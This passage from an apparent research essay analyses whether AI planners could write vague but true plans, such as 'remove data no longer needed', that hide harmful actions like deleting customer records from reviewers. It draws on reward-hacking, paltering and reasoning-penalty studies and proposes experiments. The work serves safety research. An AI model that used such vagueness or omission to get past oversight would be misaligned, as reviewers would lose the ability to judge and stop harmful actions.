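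*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) reports an older experiment that is harder to interpret. In it, 96 people played a two-person game over 21 rounds. Each player decided whether to contribute to a shared project, whose value was low, intermediate or high with equal chances. Only the leader knew the value. The leader chose whether to contribute and sent a message, and then the follower chose.

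At the intermediate value, each player got 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did. If only one contributed, that player got 30 and the other got 100. A selfish follower who knew the value was intermediate would therefore keep the money, but one who thought it was equally likely to be intermediate or high would expect to earn more by contributing. So the leader had a reason to hide an intermediate value.

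When leaders had to name a single value, they lied in more than 70% of the rounds with an intermediate value, mostly by claiming it was high. When they could also name several values or send a blank message, precise lies fell to about 32% and vague messages made up 40%. When the value was high, leaders usually stated it and were vague only 19% of the time, so an alert follower should have taken a vague message as a warning.

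Leaders who contributed sent the message "intermediate or high" only 15 times, and the value was high in two of those cases. Followers still contributed after 71% of these messages, compared with 87% after a leader claimed that the value was high. The difference was too small to be statistically significant in this sample.

Vagueness doesn't seem to have fooled the followers, because they also contributed 74% of the time after a contributing leader told them outright that the value was intermediate. That figure was 33% when leaders could send only precise messages. With more messages to interpret, followers seem to have ignored them and copied the leader's action. A plan reviewer has no action to copy, because the work hasn't started. The players' interests also overlapped more than in the storage example, since on average both gained when the follower contributed without knowing the exact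 value.

### Is a vague but true plan deceptive?

Égré and Icard (2018), in *Lying and Vagueness*, argue that vagueness helps dishonest speakers as well as honest ones who are unsure. Well-informed speakers can mislead by being deliberately imprecise to withhold information from the listener, or by exploiting a word's unclear boundaries to make a statement that is true in one sense and false in another. Égré and Icard call these last statements half-truths and hesitate to class them all as lies, because a statement that isn't clearly true isn't always false.

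The storage plan could combine vagueness with a half-truth. It uses the general word "data" without mentioning the customer records. "No longer needed" may be only half true if the company has stopped using the records but customers still rely on them.

Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, draw a related distinction between the psychological burden of saying something one believes to be false and that of trying to create or maintain a false belief. Someone who palters, or misleads with literally true statements, bears only the second. In their experiments, with 3,615 participants, a sender who knew an inconvenient fact could either tell the truth or use the one kind of deception available to them. More senders deceived when they could do it through a partial truth or silence than when they had to lie directly, although they expected a lie to work at least as well.

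Evasion appealed to senders partly because they could deny it. The sender in this game sometimes really was uninformed, so a receiver could never be sure an evasive sender was hiding anything. When the researchers told senders that receivers would find out afterwards, the gap between evasion and lying narrowed considerably. Among the evasions, receivers found partial truths more convincing than silence or a claim of ignorance. A planner might therefore do better with a plan full of true but harmless detail than with an obviously empty one.

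A ban on false statements does not stop a planner from gaining by being vague. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, asked people to report a number from 1 to 10 that they had seen in private, and paid them more for higher numbers. In some tasks people could report several numbers, and the experimenter picked one at random to decide the payment. Someone who had seen a 3 could report "3 or 10" without lying, and the number picked would be 6.5 on average. When responses were anonymous, allowing such reports reduced lying but raised the average reported number.

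A vague plan doesn't deceive a reviewer who has followed the unravelling argument and so assumes the worst, but the planner would have no reason to be vague with that reviewer. A planner submits a vague plan because it expects its reviewer to think only build files will be deleted. That expectation makes the plan deceptive, more than the lack of detail does. Writing "The executor will choose what to delete, and may choose customer records" would leave the same choice open without misleading anyone.

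### Gaps that suit both sides

People sometimes leave gaps in an agreement on purpose, without meaning to deceive anyone. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argued that a well-designed contract may need gaps. If a court can't verify some of what the parties do, it can be best to leave other obligations unspecified, even ones a court could verify. The traditional explanations for why contracts are so often vague or incomplete were that writing everything down is expensive and that nobody can foresee everything.

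Leaving a contract term open lets one party respond to behavior that it can see but couldn't prove. For example, an office manager can tell whether the cleaners are thorough but would struggle to demonstrate it in court. The cleaners have more reason to be careful if their contract leaves renewal open than if it guarantees renewal.

A reviewer could use the same idea by approving the storage plan for one disk and leaving the rest undecided until it has seen how the executor handles that one. Both sides then know about the gap, and the reviewer decides how to fill it. With strategic vagueness, the executor fills the gap, and the reviewer may not realize there was anything to decide. So evidence that a planner deliberately left something open isn't enough to show that it was trying to get something past the reviewer.

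### What the intentional case assumes about an AI planner

The economic argument assumes a salesman who wants to sell. To gain from being vague, an AI planner would similarly need an aim that the reviewer doesn't know about or wouldn't accept. That aim could be as ordinary as freeing storage, if the planner is rewarded for every gigabyte it frees but not for keeping customers' records safe.

The planner would also need a model of the reviewer, but this could be much cruder than the calculation in the table, which requires details such as the reviewer's limit of 10 and the share of planners who are informed. A planner knows enough to benefit from being vague if it has learned that reviewers reject plans that name customer records but approve plans that say "data no longer needed".

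If nobody checks the log, a planner willing to lie does better by writing "temporary build files only", which any reviewer would approve, than by being vague. Deliberate vagueness makes most sense for a planner whose training discourages false statements, or one that faces later checks good enough to catch actions that contradict the plan but not bad choices about details the plan left open.

The shakiest assumption seems to be consistency between planning and execution. A salesman who conceals a defect has nothing more to do, because the defect is already in the product. A vague plan does harm only if the executor later makes the harmful choice. If the planner and the executor are separate runs of a model, and only the approved text passes between them, the executor has no more information than the reviewer and may well delete the build files instead.

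A planner could get around this by leaving notes for the executor, by carrying out the plan itself in the same session, or by counting on an executor with the same savings target to reach the same decision. The last option is probably the easiest because it needs no coordination. Working in one session is not fully reliable, because an agent that forgets its own technical decisions within hours, as one developer described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, can't count on later making the choice its vague plan left open.

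## Could selection for approval produce vague plans without intent?

A planner that is vague on purpose needs an aim its reviewer wouldn't accept and some idea of what the reviewer will reject. Another planner might write the same text without either. Suppose it writes many drafts of the storage plan that vary roughly at random in what they mention, and a grader keeps the ones it scores highest. If drafts that leave out the customer records score better, the grader keeps those, and the planner doesn't need to know why.

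### A model with five decisions

The numbers in this model are invented. A storage plan has to settle five decisions. The reviewer may object to any decision the plan states, and has a 10% chance (*s*) of noticing each decision it leaves out and asking for detail. The plan passes only if the reviewer neither objects nor asks for detail.

| Decision | Chance of an objection if stated | Chance of a request if left out | Better for approval |
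|---|---|---|---|
| Run the job on Sunday night | 2% | 10% | State it |
| Keep the log on the main server | 2% | 10% | State it |
| Clear four disks at a time | 5% | 10% | State it |
| Send staff no warning | 5% | 10% | State it |
| Delete customer records | 40% | 10% | Leave it out |

A plan that states all five decisions passes with probability 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 52%. Leaving out only the customer records replaces the 0.60 with 0.90 and raises this to 78%, the highest of the 32 possible drafts. Leaving out all five decisions gives only 59%. In general, the draft most likely to pass leaves out every decision whose chance of an objection exceeds *s* and states the rest.

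Nothing in the planner represents harm, so harm matters only because the reviewer objects to harmful decisions. If the reviewer gets better at judging what a plan states but not at noticing what it omits, the pressure to be vague increases. For example, a more careful reviewer, who objected 90% of the time to deleting customer records, would pass the fully stated plan only 9% of the time but the vague one 78% of the time. A harm that the reviewer doesn't recognize creates no such pressure, so the plan would state it openly.

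The model counts a request for detail as a failure, which is often too harsh. If requests instead carried no penalty and the planner answered them truthfully, an omission would lead to rejection only if the reviewer asked about it and objected to the answer. For the customer records, that would happen 10% × 40% = 4% of the time. A plan that left out all five decisions would pass 95% of the time, and stating a decision would never improve a plan's chance of approval, so the effect of selection depends on how heavily requests are penalized as well as how often reviewers make them.

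A more serious problem is that the model holds the decisions fixed. The planner could decide to delete only build files and say so. If reviewers object to that decision 2% of the time, the plan passes 85% of the time, more often than the vague one. Selection for approval therefore favors hiding a bad decision over stating it, but it favors stating a good decision over both. It favors vagueness only if none of the drafts contains an acceptable decision, or if something other than approval keeps the bad decision in the plan.

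### What the reviewer fills in

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out a more general theory. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgments of a system's behavior determine its reward, in cases where people see only part of what happened. A person sees an observation *o* and forms a belief B about which sequence of events lies behind it. If G(*s*′) is the real value of a possible sequence *s*′, training rewards the value the person expects:

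G_obs = Σ B(*s*′ | *o*) · G(*s*′)

The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds the value of what really happened. The reviewer in the storage example makes this error, if we treat the plan description as the observation and count harm as negative value.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can send error messages to a place where nobody will see them. If the person takes the absence of errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide them. In another example, it clutters the output with verbose logs. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best to the people evaluating it is not actually the best one, it must make them overestimate it more than the best policy would, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof doesn't depend on what the system intends. Reviewers encourage omission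 when they assume that whatever a plan leaves out is harmless, but they may encourage padding if they treat every gap as suspicious.

The problem disappears if the person reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the system behaves, much as Milgrom's rational buyer was right on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They assume that what people see depends only on the state of the world, which leaves out systems that report on their own actions. A planner writes everything its reviewer reads, which probably makes the problem worse.

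### Choosing among drafts

The simplest way to select for approval involves no training. The planner writes several drafts, a grader scores them, and the reviewer receives the highest-scoring one. Suppose the planner has decided to delete customer records and accidentally leaves the deletion out of 5% of its drafts. The chance that at least one draft omits it is 56% with 16 drafts and 96% with 64. A grader that ranks drafts by their chance of approval will put that draft first. This selection doesn't change the planner, so the effect ends when developers stop choosing among drafts.

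### Training on approval alone

Reinforcement learning changes the planner. Suppose for simplicity that each round of training reproduces drafts in proportion to how often reviewers approve them. The odds of omitting the customer records then grow by a factor of 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 per round. An omission found in 5% of drafts at the start would appear in 7% after one round and 75% after ten. Real training algorithms adjust the odds differently, but they also make text that is approved more often more common.

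*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from late 2025, describes how such a process strengthens some "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it causes earns reward. It need not involve a long-term goal, and one of the essay's examples is a preference for closing every bracket opened in code. A tendency to write the vague word "data" in storage plans could be just as narrow.

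The essay also explains that selection often falls short because many current models never try tricks that would have earned more reward, so they finish training without learning them. This gives some protection against elaborate tricks but very little against vagueness, since vague sentences are common in ordinary writing and a planner will produce some without encouragement.

A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can have radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. That omission matters because a planner that thought about why its plans pass could start to use vague phrasing deliberately, even if it began as a habit.

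Training on approval alone removes one reason to be vague. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses each action to maximize its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. This gives the agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards. Their method counts only the current step's reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that step will be in the future, and they prove that this removes the incentive.

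A planner trained this way gains nothing by making the executor's job easier. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it still gains by making a plan look better than it is. They add that this exploitation can become more likely when an agent explains its action before the overseer rates it, which is largely what a plan description does.

### Training on approval and results

Developers have good reason to reward results as well, since a plan that everyone likes may not work. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a search system whose planner divides a question into smaller tasks for an executor. The paper warns that optimizing the planner on its own could make the whole system perform worse, and proposes rewarding the planner based on the final answer and users' feedback.

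Rewarding results changes which draft of the storage plan wins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deleting build files meets the savings target 20% of the time, and that an executor free to delete customer records meets it 90% of the time.

| What the plan says | Passes review | Meets the target if approved | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete customer records" | 52% | 90% | 47% |
| "Delete build files only" | 85% | 20% | 17% |
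| "Remove data no longer needed" | 78% | 90% | 70% |

Approval alone favored the honest, harmless plan. If the reward also counts results, that plan ranks last and the vague plan ranks first, because the vague plan gets most of the harmless plan's approval and all of the harmful plan's results.

Open wording also has option value, which is the benefit of being able to decide later with more information. Suppose that deleting old backups frees enough space on half of the disks, and only deleting customer records does so on the other half. A plan that names either one meets the target half the time, while a plan that says "data" meets it every time because the executor can look at the disk first. For any two options with uncertain rewards X and Y:

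E[max(X, Y)] ≥ max(E[X], E[Y])

An executor that chooses after the rewards are known does at least as well, on average, as one that commits to an option in advance. This is also true when the choices are harmless, but the executor will pick whichever option scores best on the later reward, which here measures free space.

Farquhar and colleagues studied a similar incentive in programming. Their agent wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were too easy. Bad code can pass such tests, just as a bad deletion can fit a loose plan.

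Option value, like deliberate vagueness, depends on somebody checking the work against the plan. Such checks are sensible, but they also give the planner a reason to write plans that are hard to violate. Scoring planners on how closely they follow their plans can have a similar effect, since a short plan contains fewer commitments to break.

### Is it a mistake to aim at a grader's approval?

In 2022, Alex Turner argued against building agents whose goal is to get high evaluations for their plans. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* illustrates the argument with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. Her evaluations contain errors, such as rating a plan that involves the gym teacher a little too highly because she finds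 him attractive. A child who cares about her evaluations has a reason to look for such errors, while a child who cares about working hard might benefit from one by accident but has no reason to look for it.

Part of the argument is purely statistical. Anyone who picks the highest-scoring option tends to pick one whose score overstates its quality. This is called the optimizer's curse. If all the options are equally good and the scoring errors follow a normal distribution, the winning score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options and about 2.5 with 100. Turner thinks the curse is mild when a person chooses among a few research projects, and extreme when a capable agent deliberately searches for plans that fool its grader.

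Turner's argument is about what an agent is trying to achieve, so it doesn't fully apply to a planner that has only picked up a habit of phrasing. The optimizer's curse does apply, and a reviewer can easily overrate a vague plan. Turner worries most about plans so strange that nobody would normally think of them, but "Remove data no longer needed" is an ordinary sentence. The error comes from the reviewer's own guess about what it covers, so it can happen even if everything the planner says is true.

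Critics replied that selection can go wrong in other designs too. Developers have to train a value such as working hard into an agent, and if they reward the wrong thing, the agent may pursue it just as vigorously. An AI meant to make diamonds might learn to make pictures of diamonds because its trainers mistook the pictures for real diamonds. The critics therefore thought it unfair to compare a flawed grader with perfectly instilled values.

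Turner answers that values can be imperfect and still work. For example, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. Turner also argues that an agent able to think about its own reasoning would avoid plans likely to fool it, because fooling itself would defeat its purpose. A grader, by contrast, has to withstand an agent that is trying to fool it. Critics responded that the grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors.

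Another disagreement was about how much safety comes from considering only a few plans. A smaller search weakens the optimizer's curse, but critics pointed out that it provides no safety by itself, because something has to generate those plans. This seems right for vagueness, since a planner that has already learned in training to use vague terms like "data" may use them in every draft, even if it writes only three.

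The critics' most useful suggestion for plan review is that a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as its text. A grader that had seen the planner's list of folders wouldn't have to guess what "data" meant. Turner's preferred design doesn't clearly avoid the problem, because an agent that sincerely cares about customers could still have learned its phrasing from training that scored its plans.

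### Pressures toward detail

Many graders prefer detail, which works against vagueness. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias" in language models that act as judges, which give more credit to answers with specific details such as numbers, citations and technical terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists the same bias and warns that it comes from ignoring whether the details are correct. Both papers also describe a bias toward longer answers.

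These biases favor detail in general, whether or not it concerns the decision that matters. In the five-decision model, naming the customer records lowers approval by 26 percentage points, so the preference for detail would have to raise approval by more than that to offset the loss. Even then, the planner could get the same increase by specifying the format of the log instead. A preference for detail is likely to produce long plans that still leave out the decision that matters.

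A rubric can be more precise. For each rubric item, the grader in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* checks the relevant part of a research plan against seven general guidelines. One calls for a "detailed specific solution", and a plan that violates any of the seven gets no credit for that item. Wang and colleagues also show the rubric to a copy of the model that acts as a teacher before they use the rubric as the reward. This should make the planner attend even more closely to what the rubric covers.

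In the model, such a rubric makes *s* very high for the decisions it covers. For other decisions, both *s* and the chance of an objection may be close to zero, so the reward barely depends on whether the plan mentions them. The co-scientist project also penalizes plans longer than 750 words. The penalty is reasonable because rubric rewards encourage longer plans, but a strict limit gives a planner a reason to drop whatever the rubric doesn't cover.

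Some graders don't reward detail. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that models used as graders preferred vague answers more often than people did, though the study tested answers to questions, not plans. The researchers suggest that vague statements may attract less criticism in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, a grader could learn from its training to accept vague answers.

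The executor may also need the detail. If it sees only the approved text, a thin plan could lead to poor work, and a planner rewarded for results would learn to include more detail. But in the storage example, the vague plan scores higher than the openly harmful one until the vague plan's success rate falls from 90% to below 60%. If the same model plans and executes in one session, it already has the details it left out, so the pressure to include them may be very weak.

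### What the account predicts

If selection is responsible, plans should be vague mainly about decisions that reviewers would object to, and precise about the rest. A planner that is only saving effort would leave out whatever is tedious to write. The vagueness about objectionable decisions should increase with more drafts or more training, and decrease if graders ask about missing decisions more often. It should be stronger when developers reward results as well as approval, especially if the only options reviewers would accept perform badly.

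Researchers could test this account by training a planner with graders that object to something harmless, such as running jobs on Tuesdays, on tasks that can only run on a Tuesday. If the account is right, the plans would stop naming the day. That result would show that graders' objections can lead to vagueness even when there is no harm to hide, but it wouldn't rule out that the planner had worked out what its graders disliked. To check for that, researchers could tell the trained planner that its new reviewer doesn't object to Tuesdays. A planner that was trying to please its reviewer should start naming the day again, while one with only a habit of phrasing might well keep leaving it out.

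Several findings would count against the account. If reviewers ask about missing decisions more often than they object to bad ones, stating every decision would improve a plan's chance of approval, and the argument would fail at its first step. Stronger selection might also make plans more explicit about objectionable decisions, or lead planners to replace those decisions with better ones and state them. Replacement is a real possibility when developers reward approval alone, since the openly harmless storage plan had the best chance of passing. Finally, plans might be equally vague in the same places before any selection, which would suggest that the planner learned to write that way from ordinary human text.

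## What have training experiments found about vague and misleading text?

If selection for approval makes plans vague, the effect should appear when researchers train a model on a grader's scores. None of the experiments below follows a plan from approval to execution. The closest ones only train models to write research plans. The rest use medical and science answers, shopping advice or a model's written reasoning, so they can show how graders treat incomplete text but not what an executor would do with it.

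### Plans trained against a demand for detail

The grader in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* penalizes vagueness. It gives no credit for a rubric item if the relevant passage violates any of seven guidelines. The guideline on detail requires the plan to specify fully how to do what the item asks, without vague terms, ambiguity or "claims of handling something without doing so". The reward is the share of items that earn credit, so a plan that addresses all ten items but is vague on three scores 0.7.

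Before training, the model's plans broke this guideline more often than any other. They became more specific during training, according to both the grader and Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model that was not used in the training. After about 140 steps, the grader still rated the plans as improving in detail, but Claude did not. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which the team suspects misled the grader. The team's main results use the version from step 100, before the ratings diverged.

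Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the initial and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts to a goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. But when they judged which plan made it clearer what to do, under instructions that plans should not be vague, they chose the trained model's plan only 43.7% of the time. This may not mean the trained model's plans were vaguer, because the experts' comments often described the initial model's plans as simpler but vague. A plan can be specific and still hard to follow if it has too many parts. The experts also chose the trained model's plan as more feasible only 36.4% of the time.

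The team tested the guidelines more cleanly by training a smaller model twice, once with the rubric and the guidelines and once with the rubric alone. Model judges found the plans from the version trained with the guidelines clearer to execute in 74.8% of comparisons. The team removed all seven guidelines together, so the comparison doesn't show the separate effect of the guideline on detail. The judges matched the experts' majority view on clarity only 50% to 66% of the time.

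Some of the vagueness existed before any selection. Llama 3.1 8B, another model the team tried, wrote overly vague plans at first, and the team credits training with teaching it to explain its choices. The share of rubric items its plans satisfied rose from 4.9% to 18.5%.

Plans also grew much longer in early runs, partly because a longer plan is likely to touch on more rubric items. The team caps the finished plan at 750 words but doesn't limit the model's reasoning beforehand. A plan over the cap loses a full point, as much as it could earn by satisfying every item.

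In *PaperGym*, Wang and colleagues reuse the general guidelines but combine the scores differently. Criteria specific to the question make up 70% of the reward and general ones 30%. If there are seven general criteria, a plan that fails only on detail loses about 4% of the possible reward. In the co-scientist project, a vague passage loses all the credit for its rubric item. The same demand for detail could therefore give the co-scientist planner a much stronger incentive to be specific than the *PaperGym* planner.

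These experiments show that training with a grader can remove vagueness from plans, at least for a while. They don't test the case that matters most here, in which a plan leaves out an objectionable choice, because the research plans involved no such choice.

### Graders that fill in what a text leaves out

Requiring detail works only if the grader can tell when it is missing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often graders give undeserved credit. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the grader's decisions every 25 training steps but did not affect the reward.

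Their main measure is the exploitation rate. It covers only criteria that the grader credits now but did not credit at the previous check:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and every panel member rejects 8 of them, the rate is 40%. A credit doesn't count against the grader if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

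With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Yet on answers from the untrained model, this grader had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Training makes whatever earns credit more common, including what earns it by mistake, so a grader's accuracy on ordinary text is a poor guide to its accuracy on text from a model trained to score well with it.

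Part of the rise may come from how it is measured. Once a model has learned to meet the criteria it can actually satisfy, few correct credits are left to gain, so mistakes make up a larger share of new credits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the weak grader's reward kept rising after the panel's had leveled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in medicine, so it wasn't limited to the smallest model.

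With the stronger grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. That is a large improvement, but about a fifth of new credits were still wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues then used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The invented examples in this table show what each mistake would look like in a review of the storage plan.

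| Grader's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a backup and a warning to staff, and the plan mentions only the backup |
| Treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | The rubric asks the plan to protect customer records, and the plan says only that it will remove "data no longer needed" |
| Matches at the wrong level of specificity | 29.4% | The rubric asks which backups will go, and the plan says it will "deal with old backups" |

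Each of these mistakes lets a text pass while leaving a choice open. The grader that treats unstated content as stated makes the same error as the reviewer who pictured only build files. The model received more undeserved credit of every kind during training, but the mix of mistakes barely changed, so there is no sign that it learned to leave things unstated in particular. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

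People may be more forgiving than these models. In the co-scientist project, the experts tended to accept a rubric item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. The individual model judges accepted only 22% to 49% of the items that most experts accepted. This evidence does come from plans, and it suggests that a human reviewer may also judge a vague plan leniently.

### Detail that misses the decision

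Training against a rubric made answers longer and did not make them empty. Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak grader and 2.8 times as long with the stronger one. Science answers became 2.4 and 1.6 times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out.

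In the medical run with the stronger grader, the panel of models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when judging without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. These answers make too many claims, some of them false, which is a different fault from vagueness.

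A long answer can still leave out the most important decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces this to the way most rubrics add up points for separate criteria. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only a topic lowered it by 0.4. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is no more than the change from a harmless paraphrase and about an eighth of the gain from naming an item.

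The researchers then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on this kind of reward. The smaller model's score for covering the rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular patient. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

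Cutting the trained answers by 42% left the physician-criteria score unchanged, so length was not the main cause. Grouping the same criteria so that an answer had to meet all of them together recovered a third of the loss. The researchers' full method, which also removes a group's credit when an answer fails in specified ways, scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model. The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model.

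This fits the earlier prediction that a general preference for detail would produce long plans that omit the important decision. In the medical answers, though, the key decision was sometimes present but hard to find. Burying a decision doesn't give the system more latitude, because the text still rules out the alternatives, although a hurried reviewer might miss it.

### When a false answer pays better than a vague one

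A grader that can't check the facts may reward misleading statements, which are worse than vague ones. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In a simulated shop, a user asks for a product with a certain feature and can see only the price. The researchers varied whether the model knew that the cheapest product had the feature, knew that it lacked it, or didn't know either way. A second model then classified what the assistant had told the user. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it knew the product lacked the feature or didn't know either way.

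| What the model knew | What it told the user | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Nothing about the feature | Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks the feature | The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| The product lacks the feature | Uncertain | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| The product lacks the feature | The product lacks it | 61.9% | 25.8% |

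The fall from 62.3% to 9.7% means that the model mostly stopped admitting it didn't know. The fall from 26.3% to 6.3% is more relevant to strategic vagueness, because in those cases the model knew the bad news and could have avoided reporting it by being noncommittal. After training, it was noncommittal less often and made false claims instead. This agrees with the earlier argument that lying works better than vagueness for a planner that is willing to lie and that nobody checks.

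The same training increased language that was misleading but not plainly false. Weasel words, vague qualifiers such as "may help in some cases", rose by 26.8%, and paltering rose by 57.8%. It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentage points. The increases were much smaller on two other sets of prompts, where weasel words rose the most, by just under 10% on each.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how each kind of language affected users' choices. After training, the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled, while weasel words no longer had a measurable effect. A vague qualifier may at least show users that something is uncertain, which a selection of favorable facts does not. The storage plan resembles paltering in this respect, because "data no longer needed" doesn't sound like a hedge.

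The two models that Liang and colleagues trained, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of these effects may not carry over to the agents that write plans today. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigned them and people who judged the same texts often disagreed with one another. However, larger models of the period produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked when a prompt told them to serve a company's interests as well as the user's. Conflicting aims can thus have a similar effect without further training.

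### Penalizing what a model admits

Whether vagueness comes from selection or strategy, a model should stop mentioning something if graders object to it. The closest test of this is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model could earn reward by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task as intended. A penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well, where it sometimes discussed them.

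According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

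Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run, although the comparison measured only how often the model mentioned shortcuts, not how often it took them.

The run resembles training a planner by rewarding results and penalizing open descriptions of bad methods. The penalty removed much of the description, but the model kept using the method. However, the model stopped mentioning its shortcuts, so the run doesn't show that it would have replaced a clear statement with a vague one. Reasoning also serves a different purpose from a plan description. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as a reason not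 to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can't exempt plan descriptions from penalties in the same way, because reviewers have to be able to reject a plan based on its description.

### Which graders encourage vagueness?

In the five-decision model, a planner gains by omitting a decision when the grader is more likely to object to it if it is included than to notice if it is left out. Several traits of graders affected these likelihoods in the experiments.

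| Trait of the grader | Likely effect on a plan | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no credit for a vague passage | More specific | Research plans |
| Assumes that unstated content is there | Vaguer | Medical and science answers |
| Adds up points for separate criteria | More detail, but the key decision can go missing | Mainly medical answers |
| Penalizes a disclosure but not its absence | Less disclosure | Written reasoning |
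| Rewards good news it can't check | Confident and false | Shopping advice |

Training on plans has given direct evidence of only one trait, and that trait makes plans more specific. The evidence that training can make plans vaguer still comes from other kinds of text.

One grader can have several of these traits. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one may not help, because the strong grader may be better both at noticing gaps and at objecting to what a plan states. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the whole grader at once, so their results can't separate the effects of these two abilities.

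### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by training a planner on approval, carrying out the plans it writes and measuring the harm. Storage cleanup would suit this test well because they could run it on copies of a system filled with invented records. They would create several hundred tasks, list the ways of carrying out each one, and assign every option a known amount of harm and freed space. Deleting build files would free enough space to meet the target in half of the tasks, while the rest would require deleting customer records.

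The planner's reward would vary between training runs:

- meeting the savings target, with no review;
- approval alone;
- approval and meeting the target;
- approval and meeting the target, with a penalty if the deletion log contradicts the plan.

Each version with a review would use two graders, one that assumes unstated choices are harmless and one that asks about any decision the plan leaves out. That makes seven combinations. Researchers should run each at least three times from different random starting points, because results can vary by chance. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per combination. Their main runs each took 16 processors about a day and a half, so 21 runs of that size would need roughly 12,000 processor-hours, plus the cost of executing the plans. A large AI company could easily pay for this.

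To measure how much latitude each plan description leaves, judges who don't know the planner's reward would mark which of the listed options fit it. The researchers would also compare how often plans omit the deletion of customer records with how often they omit a harmless decision that takes as many words to state. If plans omit both equally often, the planner is probably just saving effort. Detecting a rise in omissions from 5% to 10% would take about 435 plans each from before and after training, by the usual statistical standards.

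An executor should carry out each approved plan many times to show how often it picks each option, because latitude alone doesn't show that anyone would be harmed. Before execution, the grader would estimate the expected harm so that researchers can calculate the reviewer's error.

Half of the executions should continue in the planner's session, and half should start from a fresh copy of the model that sees the approved text and the savings target. If customer records disappear only when the session continues, the harm depends on something the planner knew but didn't write down. If they disappear in both cases, a shared target is enough to cause the harm, and a vague plan is dangerous even when the planner and executor never communicate.

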